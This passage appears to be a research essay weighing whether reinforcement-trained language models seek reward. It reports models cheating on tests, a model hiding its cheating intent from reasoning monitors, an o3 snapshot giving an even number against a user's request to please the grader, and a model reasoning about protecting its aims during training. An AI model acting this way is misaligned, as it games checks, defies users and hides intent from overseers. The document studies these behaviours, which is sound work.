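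Most of these cases show that models are disposed to cheat on tasks when they can. All of them are compatible with Turner's view, because a model that games a test may be repeating a kind of solution that training rewarded, without caring about the reward. Evidence from inside the models is harder to explain this way. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of the grader and of how easy an environment was to exploit. Altering the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it to score well.

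Such evidence is needed because models do not always write down what they are doing. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that heavily penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. In that case, a developer who counted only open admissions would think cheating was declining.

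### Findings that would separate the two views

Neither good behaviour under a good grader nor cheating under a bad one distinguishes them. A useful experiment has to put what the grader rewards in conflict with what the user or developer wants. The experiment on promise-breaking did this by giving copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about the grader. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before the researchers changed its beliefs, so it had apparently already been acting as if this were true.

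Højmark and colleagues also tested morally neutral preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted one style and users wanted the other, and a second copy learned the reverse. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later training snapshots followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

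Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. Neither model had learned to cheat by choosing a coding style, so training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something more general than a few exploits.

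These results count against a strong reading of Turner's view, on which reinforcement learning would not make a model's choices depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They do not yet show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise completed the task, as did writing code in either style, so the models never had to give up the task for the reward. In one example that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 snapshot deliberately gave an even number. The researchers picked this transcript for illustration, but in their tests designed to elicit such behaviour, the early and late snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

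The snapshots had no safety training and came from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. A negative result with this method would also be hard to interpret, since a model might not have absorbed the new belief or might have recognised the test.

None of this tests Cohen and colleagues' central claim that an agent will take over the channel that delivers its reward, because satisfying a grader leaves that channel alone. A direct test would train a capable model only where it could not alter its reward, then give it the chance to in a contained setting. In one condition the model would believe that the alteration raised its reward, and in the other that it had no effect. If the model made the change only in the first condition, at the expense of its task, that would favour Cohen and colleagues, especially if stronger models did it more often. If it understood the opportunity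 and kept working on its task, that would favour Turner. If it tampered equally often in both conditions, that would suggest a general habit of exploiting any opening it finds.

Even a clear preference for reward would not show why a model seeks it. The model might want reward for its own sake, or it might seek a high score so that training leaves its other aims unchanged. Models with either motive behave alike under supervision, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish them. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that another language model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. A model that reasons this way could accept a lower reward now to protect an existing aim. An agent that wanted only the reward for the present task would have no reason to do so.
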